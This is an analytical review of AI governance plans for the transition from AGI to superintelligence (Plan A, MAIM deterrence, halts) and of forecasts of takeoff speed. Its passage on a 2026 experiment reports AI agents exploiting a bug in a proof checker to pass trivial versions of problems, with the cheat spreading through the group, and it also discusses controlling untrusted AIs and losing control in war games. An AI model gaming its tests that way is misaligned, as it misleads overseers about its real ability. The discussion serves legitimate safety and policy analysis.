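In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion. He expects the gap to last years at least, because companies will be slow to deploy AGI, will need new technical ideas and will have to build more computing capacity. He thinks this period will be the most dangerous for AI policy, but he advises against drafting policies for superintelligence now.

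Leicht starts from the power that states will have in those years. Training the most advanced AI is hard to hide because it takes so many chips and so much electricity, so a capable state could influence whether anyone builds superintelligence, who does, and under what rules. AGI will also have made AI a leading political issue, and governments will be open to drastic measures they would not consider today. Some will be prudent, but others could be disastrous. Hastily nationalising AI companies, for instance, could leave power permanently in a few hands.

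AGI may meanwhile have damaged governments' ability to choose well. Leicht expects AI agents to displace white-collar workers, including young people and wealthy, politically active ones. Their anger could push governments to crack down on AI or adopt welfare schemes that no state can afford. Countries without access to the best AI could lose whole industries, such as remote office work, and some might start a war before a rival's lead grew. He gives Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 as one precedent. Legislatures would have to follow all this while receiving urgent warnings on every subject at once, and might miss the most important ones.

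So he would protect the ability to make policy and decide what the policies should be later. He recommends working with unions and political parties on job losses before the subject becomes partisan, spreading access to advanced AI among countries, and bringing people who understand AI into government. He thinks specific proposals for superintelligence have mostly turned out not to apply, because nobody yet knows what the systems will be like.

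This is good advice for detailed rules, but less so for equipment. A device that detects whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers should be useful under many different rules. Leicht's own forecast also counts against waiting, because a legislature in the state he describes would struggle to start from nothing. Alexander disagrees with Leicht, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Leicht also says his argument does not cover a rapid intelligence explosion, which would leave the least time to improvise.

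Other analysts look for the greatest danger earlier. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly by Perry World House and RAND, considers whether that danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

### Plan A, a managed delay

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the most detailed attempt so far to plan through to superintelligence. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it on 9 July 2026 in *AI 2040*, calling it a recommendation and not a prediction. In their scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

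Once the two governments agree, they halt the training of new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI is about as able as the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks people could keep such systems under control in guarded data centres even if the systems were not fully trustworthy. The AIs then spend years on alignment research, and the pause lasts until alignment is solved.

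This is a slowdown only compared with an unrestrained race. In the scenario, the economy eventually doubles about once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, while a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

Each country can count the other's chips, so neither has to trust the other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, and the monitoring requirements might then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

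That leaves 1.5 per cent of chips, which a cheating government could use for a secret project. A defender of the plan, replying on the forum copy of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimates that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. Alexander says the project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The estimate is also one reason for the plan to keep moving, since a much longer pause would give a secret project time to catch up.

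Under the plan, companies must also publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres. Outside scientists could then check for dangerous methods, or for a hidden loyalty to the company's owners in the models. Publishing would also help competitors catch up, so that no single company or country controlled the best AI. Companies would not publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights could remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, and a secret project could use them to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks open research is probably the least likely of the plan's main proposals to happen.

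The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" for deterrence. Each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. Chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps renewing their permission to run. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added since it began, so neither can use it to race faster than before.

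### Whether the deal would hold

The scenario assumes that American leaders choose wisely while everyone else, including China's leaders, behaves as they realistically would. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He thinks the most likely cause would be a regulator approving a dangerous system by mistake, and the second most likely would be a breakdown of the deal.

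In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson considers what would happen if the deal broke down. He points out that the deal holds back software while the world keeps building data centres. By his reading, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's computing power would be 25 times faster and take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

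The estimate behind these figures is uncertain. The AI Futures Project published a list of open questions the day after the scenario. Its best guess there is that cutting computing power tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds when computing power increases, a year of progress would take between six days and a month in 2033, and few governments could respond even within a month.

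The deal then depends on whether each side would really destroy the other's data centres, and Davidson gives good reasons to doubt it. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the cheating country might have copied its new model elsewhere. Most importantly, the country enforcing the deal would have to give up its own data centres too, and by the 2030s also the factories and robots that make up most of its physical economy. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence could, under Plan A, stop a country from enforcing the deal.

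Davidson would rather stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later, but few would agree to demolish it. However, software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can, and new software methods may be harder to make safe than larger versions of familiar ones. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to a proposal of this kind. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that his colleague Thomas Larsen thinks building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both verification and mutual destruction are reliable. Davidson's objections apply to two of those three conditions.

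Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks how the two governments would settle a dispute short of destroying each other's data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay objects that countries sign agreements to get something better than this. It also says that China may not want a deal if it expects to catch up anyway, and that a government able to inspect nearly all AI use could spy on nearly everyone.

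Kokotajlo replied that even an agreement without fixed procedures would improve on the present, and that the plan could allow much more private use. The first answer is hard to accept, since a deal that exposes each economy to its rival could make an ordinary quarrel more dangerous. He answered the objection about China better, arguing that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

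War games provide a little evidence. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100, and in about ten of them players began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Those games ended better on average, but not always well. In roughly two of them, players limited computing power without opening up research, learned little about alignment, and lost control of AI after a new government ended the restrictions. The people who wrote the plan also designed the games, so the results are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the odds of success. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because negotiations might otherwise take too long.

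### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also plans for superintelligence, but doesn't rely on an agreement to slow down. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think governments will compete whatever anyone advises, and ask how to keep that competition from ending in disaster.

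Hendrycks and colleagues call their answer "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country races to build superintelligence, its rivals face danger should it lose control of the result, and domination should it keep control. They therefore have reason to stop the project, with anything from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Since every country knows this, none should start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rival powers are already in this standoff, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

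Their main concern is a "strategic monopoly", in which one country no longer fears nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an effective missile shield. They treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention, so a country whose rival had it could not know which weapon to prepare for.

The rest of the strategy would be useful with or without superintelligence. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making chips domestically so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

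In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the proposal, and Mazarr later summarised their objections. They do not think the threat is credible, because without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. They argue that neither country would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat could also encourage a race, since a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to block any strike. Each side would monitor the other almost to the point of paranoia, and could start a war by misreading what it saw.

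The point about hundreds of targets is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur may need to spoil only one crucial training run and can do it secretly. But the victim can repair the damage and start again, and an attack can't deter anyone if nobody notices it. The missing threshold is a harder problem. As the critic of Plan A points out, radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning of an AI takeoff might come from experts who disagree. Plan A's open research would reduce that uncertainty, while sabotage alone would probably increase it, because governments that expect an attack have good reason to hide their work.

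Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, replaces MAIM's threat with a promise of restraint. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first. He also wants the United States to emphasize resilience, keep up in AI, and treat intelligence about AI progress as more important than reports on foreign armies. This approach fits the gradual path to superintelligence that he expects. It offers much less against a rival that is close to losing control of a powerful system, because the United States would have promised not to interfere.

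The three plans even differ on where to put data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them away from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Plan A would put them where the rival can reach them. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them so that no attack could succeed.

### Halt, delay or race carefully

People who agree that a plan must cover superintelligence can therefore still disagree about almost everything in it. Amadori and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether people believe that superintelligence's builders could control it. Those who expect the winner of the race to dominate and those who expect extinction have similar views of what superintelligence could do, but only the first group believes its builders could control it, so only they have much reason to want to finish first.

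Advocates of a halt want to stop all development of more capable AI now. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S and is sympathetic to it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers it to Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as doubting that people working with AIs would reach the right answers about alignment. Soares suspects that the honest answer would be to back off, and that people would not listen. He still thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt.

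The AI Futures Project favours a delay mainly because it expects any halt to break down. As examples of how long agreements last, Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If a halt ends after ten years without progress on alignment, the race resumes with the same dangers. Capable AIs could have spent those years on research. But a halt is safer if a deal could last for generations, or if the AIs doing the research are themselves dangerous. Kokotajlo says evidence for long-lasting agreements might change his mind.

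Others think that governments will agree to neither and that the useful work is to make a race end well. The leading company might use its lead to stop and work on safety before a rival caught up, an option the AI Futures Project calls "Burn the Lead". Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the leader to have only a short lead and do not expect it to slow down by itself. Kokotajlo ridicules the idea that three months would be enough to solve alignment, and says that developers may have to stop and start afresh at each of several stages. People who think alignment is easier, or already going well, will be less worried by a short lead.

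A forum essay, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, argues that working for an international halt need not compete with preparing for a race. Someone who considers a halt very unlikely can still support it in case it works, and someone who works for a halt can be glad that others are preparing for its failure. The essay also argues that far more money goes into making a race safer than into stopping it, so the next donation may do more good if it goes towards stopping it. One reader replied that people who intend to win the race have a reason to speed it up. This conflict is real, but it does not affect everyone who works on safety during a race. A method for detecting deception in AI would help under a halt, a delay or a race, whereas a larger data centre for the leading company would mostly help it to race.

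### A chain of uncertain steps

The main objection to planning this far ahead is that too many things have to be true at once. If the five claims behind the conclusion were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about a third. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the doubt, because if one claim is true, the others are more likely. If AI turns out to be very good at research, for example, faster progress becomes more likely, and so does a large gap between AI and people. Superintelligence could also arrive without every step happening. Leicht allows that it might come from ordinary progress, without automated research. And a one-in-three chance of the most serious event a government might ever face would be a strong reason to prepare.

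The objection has more force against a particular plan. Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe at only about 4 to 17 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, at first thought "too many low probability things have to go right", but then decided it was the best available plan for a very hard problem. Both reactions make sense. A low chance of success is a reason to look for a better plan, and to prefer measures that are still useful if the rest of the plan fails. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks verification and open research would achieve a good deal without the other parts.

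Supporters reply that high stakes can justify preparing for an unlikely event, as people do when they insure a house against fire. Cheap measures can easily meet this test. Suppose that monitoring equipment costs $5 billion, that superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of arriving while the equipment is in use, and that the equipment would then lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The equipment would reduce the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion if a catastrophe would cost more than $5 trillion, less than a fifth of what the United States produces in a year.

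The same reasoning is much less reliable when the precaution is dangerous. A policy of bombing data centres could start a war, and a halt would delay new medicines, whereas insurance does not raise the chance of a fire. Whether such measures reduce the total risk depends on how likely disaster is without them, and the estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI that Amadori and colleagues collected range from zero to more than 95 per cent. Davidson applies this to Plan A. If an unrestrained race were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, the extra computing power could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, a failed deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

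## How long the step from AGI to superintelligence might take

Anton Leicht expects the gap between AGI and superintelligence to last years at least, so he would leave detailed policy on superintelligence until later. The AI Futures Project fears a much shorter gap and wants governments to reach a deal first. Nobody has seen this transition, so both must reason from trends in today's research and from guesses about what will change once AI does the research itself.

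### Where the gap begins and ends

Genewein and colleagues set a low bar for AGI and a high bar for superintelligence (ASI). Their AGI matches a median person at most cognitive tasks. Their ASI must beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in about a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts have only 2010 technology, which prevents them from winning by building a superintelligence themselves.

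The AI Futures Project sets a much higher bar for "AGI", reserving the term for AI that can match or beat the leading human experts in nearly all cognitive tasks. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at those tasks. Two forecasters who use different definitions could therefore agree about what will happen in every year and still report very different gaps between AGI and superintelligence.

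There is no theoretical reason for AI progress to stop at human ability. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, using a measure devised by two of their co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The measure is a system's average performance across every task a computer could generate, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run, has the highest possible score. This shows that scores above human level are possible, but not how quickly AI will reach them.

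Their practical argument is that AI can use extra computing power in ways that people cannot. It can run faster, run as more copies, and hold far more in working memory. Its operators can also copy everything it has learned and pool what the copies learn afterwards.

### Growth without self-improvement

AI could move well past AGI even if it never sped up its own development. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computing. These factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year. Over ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, enough for companies to replace each copy of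 an AI running today with more copies than there are people.

Investment cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for a decade. It would multiply about 9,500 times, so even an industry that began by spending $100 billion a year would end up needing several times the world's annual output. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens without that growth. They estimate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, or about a millionfold in ten years. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

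By the same arithmetic, an AGI that cost $1 million a year to run when it first appeared would cost about $1 a year a decade later, and a company that could afford a thousand of them at the start could then afford a billion. Anyone who expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to take longer than ten years has to explain why these trends would slow, or why a billion AGIs would not amount to a superintelligence.

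### Four routes and what could block them

That last possibility is serious because a billion workers are useful only if someone can organise them. Genewein and colleagues count "scaling" and "collectives" as two of their four routes from AGI to ASI. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It could fail if investors stop paying for it, if power stations and chip factories cannot keep up, or if the chips spend too much time passing data to one another. Companies are also running out of high-quality human text. Genewein and colleagues expect simulations and AI-generated data to ease that shortage, though training naively on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

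A collective is a large group of AGIs that together achieve what none could achieve alone, as people do in a research institute. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. However, coordination takes more effort as a group grows. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things, and a million copies of one model may lack that variety. So far, groups of AI agents have gained mostly by working in parallel, and nobody knows which kinds of problem they could solve better than a single agent.

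The third route is a new paradigm, a different basic method of building AI. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current method needs additions to reach even AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends. If additions aren't enough, researchers will have to replace the method, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The advantages of a better method might also show only at a large scale, after someone has paid to build chips and software for it.

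Recursive improvement, the fourth route, includes AI writing better code for its successors. AI can also produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing itself. A group of AIs can specialise, become more efficient and use the resources it saves to grow. Weak versions of these loops already exist. Genewein and colleagues think a strong one might break down for lack of a reliable way to tell whether each new system is better.

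In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents then reported the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. If a company automated its research with groups of agents like this and its tests had a similar flaw, its AI would get better at passing the tests and might get worse at everything else. Engineers can repair a proof checker, but nobody has yet designed an adequate test of general ability beyond the human level.

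The four routes can run at the same time, and progress on one can help the others. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if progress keeps accelerating, AI might bring a series of changes, with breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than the one great change usually expected when AGI arrives. They also allow for a plateau.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such a series would be uneven, because AI would speed up mathematics and computer science sooner than drug development and would do little to speed up the people making decisions. They calculate that if the past century's inventions had arrived ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A government facing a series of such changes couldn't expect a single plan for "after AGI" to last.

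### The simplest model of self-improvement

A small mathematical model shows why experts disagree so much about recursive improvement. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Let *K* be all the research done so far. Assume that

*A* = *K*^*r*

where *r* is the return to research effort. If *r* is 2, then 1 per cent more cumulative research raises the software level by about 2 per cent. Assume also that AI does all the research, so that *K* grows at a rate proportional to *A*.

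To double *A*, researchers must multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But after a doubling, the AI also does research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling, compared with the previous one:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an *r* below 1 makes each doubling take longer. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement in the software) would take if the first took six months.

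| Return to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years |

Six months is a reasonable starting figure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which means their efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, while people still do much of the research. The table is most useful around *r* = 1, where a modest change in one uncertain number makes the difference between a gap of three years and a gap of twelve.

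The model leaves out most of what makes research slow. It treats research as pure thought, but researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run. It also ignores how long experiments take. At *r* = 2, the fourth doubling would last about two months, but a large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Companies could avoid some of that delay by improving an existing AI model instead of training a new one.

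Software efficiency also has a ceiling, because every program needs some computing power to do useful work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts that ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, which leaves room for 20 to 53 doublings. Forethought first estimated that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, then added plausible gains beyond that. It acknowledges a fair amount of guesswork. Even the low end of the range leaves room for the ten doublings in the table, but nobody knows whether turning an AGI into a superintelligence would take five doublings, ten or forty.

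### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over the research, which requires *r* to be above 1. It spread its uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of *r* covers the same distance, and about 58 per cent of the distance between 0.4 and 3.6 is above 1. The 60 per cent is less informative than it sounds, because it reflects a very wide range whose middle is slightly above 1.

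Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, rely mainly on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* in three areas of AI research, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But the data are limited, and they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. The value of *r* could be different when millions of AIs do the research, especially if many of them try the same ideas.

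*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that more workers can always replace better ones. If that were true, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, finds this implausible and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power.

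An intelligence explosion requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to do more of the research tasks, and the slower of the two limits its pace. If AI became a thousand times cheaper to run but still couldn't do a fifth of the tasks, human researchers would have to do that fifth, and the rest of the work would be held up until they finished. If AI could do nearly every task but became no cheaper, companies would have to spread the same chips across more work.

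Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every four to seven months. He estimated efficiency from published figures on how quickly the computing needed for fixed tasks falls. The return on capability came out at 3.45, well above 1, though its 95 per cent range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency was 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, which varied every input across its range of uncertainty.

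The result is close to even odds, and the model omits factors that could push it either way. It does not account for the need for computing power in training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, although companies are adding to both. Still, three different methods have produced central estimates between 1.07 and 1.9, which all imply acceleration, though each has a good chance of being wrong. This evidence is too uncertain for planners to either assume or rule out a runaway process.

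### Forecasts of the gap itself

Tom Davidson built an early model of takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed that AI's capability depends on effective compute, and that scaling up and improving present methods would be enough to produce AGI. He then estimated how much effective compute would have to grow between the start and end of takeoff, and how fast companies could achieve that growth as AI took over more of their work.

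In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 10 per cent chance that takeoff would last under three months, 25 per cent under a year, 50 per cent under three years and 80 per cent under ten. He assumed that AGI would arrive by 2100 and warned that his numbers were still changing. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them, which is roughly where most definitions of AGI begin. His forecast is therefore better evidence of how much warning people would have before AGI than of the time from AGI to superintelligence, though people sometimes quote it for the latter.

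The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence with a model that simulates an AI company. People and AIs write code and choose experiments, and the AIs gradually do more of the work as their software improves. The first milestone is the "Automated Coder", which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later milestones are AI that beats the top human experts, and then superintelligence. Skill at choosing experiments, or "research taste", matters a lot in this process. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimates that the best researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as a median colleague's.

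Forecasts of when takeoff will start have moved in both directions. When the AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025, it put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An update that summer changed the dates little but forecast a somewhat slower takeoff.

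Very fast takeoffs are less likely in the takeoff forecast that accompanies *AI 2040* than in earlier versions, because the new forecast simulates training runs. Earlier versions let a company benefit from new algorithms at once, but many improvements help only after the company has trained another model. The AI Futures Project added training runs because it needed to estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow progress.

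The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand to account for what they think the model still lacks. Lifland shortened takeoff to allow for AI that designs and builds better chips and automates the rest of the economy. Brendan Halstead thought that including chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he capped the length in many of his simulations at two, five or ten years. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has steps that nobody thought to model. Halstead's limits apply only to the period between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts, and do not include the additional time needed to reach superintelligence.

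Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. The AI 2040 scenario would reach superintelligence in 2030 without its deal. These dates suggest a gap of one or two years, though the first is a personal median and the second comes from a story with a chosen timeline. All these forecasts assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows. An accident, a new law or a public backlash could lengthen the gap even if the technical estimates are right.

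### The case for a decade or more

Low returns to research would be enough to produce a long gap. At *r* = 0.8, well inside the ranges that Forethought and Tadepalli give, ten doublings would take 12 years even if AI did all the research. Other fields give some reason to expect low returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

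They don't think a labour shortage would hold AI back for long. A company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, whereas training human researchers takes years. But this solves only the labour shortage. If the new AI researchers all need to run experiments, those experiments will need the same chips the researchers run on.

The need for large experiments may be the strongest reason to expect a slow transition. Ideas that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. If companies have to test new ideas at close to full scale, each generation of models will need bigger experiments than the last. Chan and colleagues report that, in that case, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. However, researchers can already use very small models to predict some results in larger ones, and AI might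 improve those predictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data can settle the question.

If experiments do slow improvements in software, progress will depend more on the supply of chips. An AI company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction. AI could help design the chip and plan the factory, but workers would still have to build the factory.

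A shortage of data could also slow some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Automatic checking partly removes this limit in mathematics, coding and much of AI research, but progress in biology may be limited by how fast cells grow.

DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner proposes a deeper obstacle, which he and his colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on an equally vast amount of text from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If superintelligence must form new concepts from raw observation and test them against the world, it can advance only as fast as experimental science. The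 AI proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because people had already stated the problems. Even if the barrier limits each AI, a large group of them might still outperform any group of people.

The definition of superintelligence can also lengthen the gap. Genewein and colleagues require AI to outperform people in virtually every field, so the date depends on the fields where AI progresses most slowly. An AI could far exceed people at hacking and AI research two years after AGI and still not count as superintelligent ten years later because it had not mastered medicine or manufacturing. A long gap under this definition would give a defence ministry little reassurance, because it would face the hacking long before AI met the definition.

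MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most direct argument against a long gap. They calculate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI adds little to the overall growth rate while its share of the work is small, but that rate jumps once AI can do about as much work as people, even without a feedback loop.

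The argument is convincing for work that consists of thinking, but much less so for work that involves waiting. A gap of a decade or more therefore remains possible, but its most likely causes are slow experiments, scarce chips or a political decision to slow down, rather than a shortage of researchers.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have quickly automated much of their own work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or generating research ideas.

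These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code but people spend their days checking it, research may hardly speed up. AI may also write code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. The AI Futures Project compares several in its summer update. A METR study found that AI made coding between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated their own speed-up at about four times, but people often misjudge their own productivity, and Anthropic's employees have reasons to think well of its products. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. After weighing this evidence, Kokotajlo estimated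 that AI makes coding twice as fast.

The growth rate of AI's speed-up to coding may matter more than its current size. Kokotajlo subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means no help, and estimates that the remainder doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder when coding is about 20 times as fast as it would be without AI. Starting from twice as fast in mid-2026, that would take 21 months. If the true speed-up were only 1.04 times, it would take about 44 months, and if it were four times, about 13. If the doubling time is right, critics and enthusiasts who disagree sharply about today's benefits could therefore be less than three years apart on when the Automated Coder arrives.

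The doubling time is the weak point because it relies heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys. The reported speed-up in those surveys rose from 1.25 to four times in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier one was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a different kind of average. Kokotajlo allows for some of these problems by using a longer doubling time than the surveys imply.

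Faster coding also speeds up research less than it appears to. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and the other half on work such as deciding what to try and working out why something failed. Making the coding 20 times as fast would not quite double the researcher's output, because the other work would take as long as before. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

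However, they report that AI sometimes beats experts at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated system has also generated ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the conference itself, and expert reviewers rejected the open-ended papers in Kapoor and colleagues' tests. The two results suggest that AI can now carry out some research projects from start to finish, but not yet reliably.

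Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They tentatively extend recent trends and expect that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that take people months.

### What would narrow the range

Better measurements of efficiency progress would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of progress would remove 45 per cent of this uncertainty, while all his other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, but the companies building the most advanced models have the data that could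 determine it.

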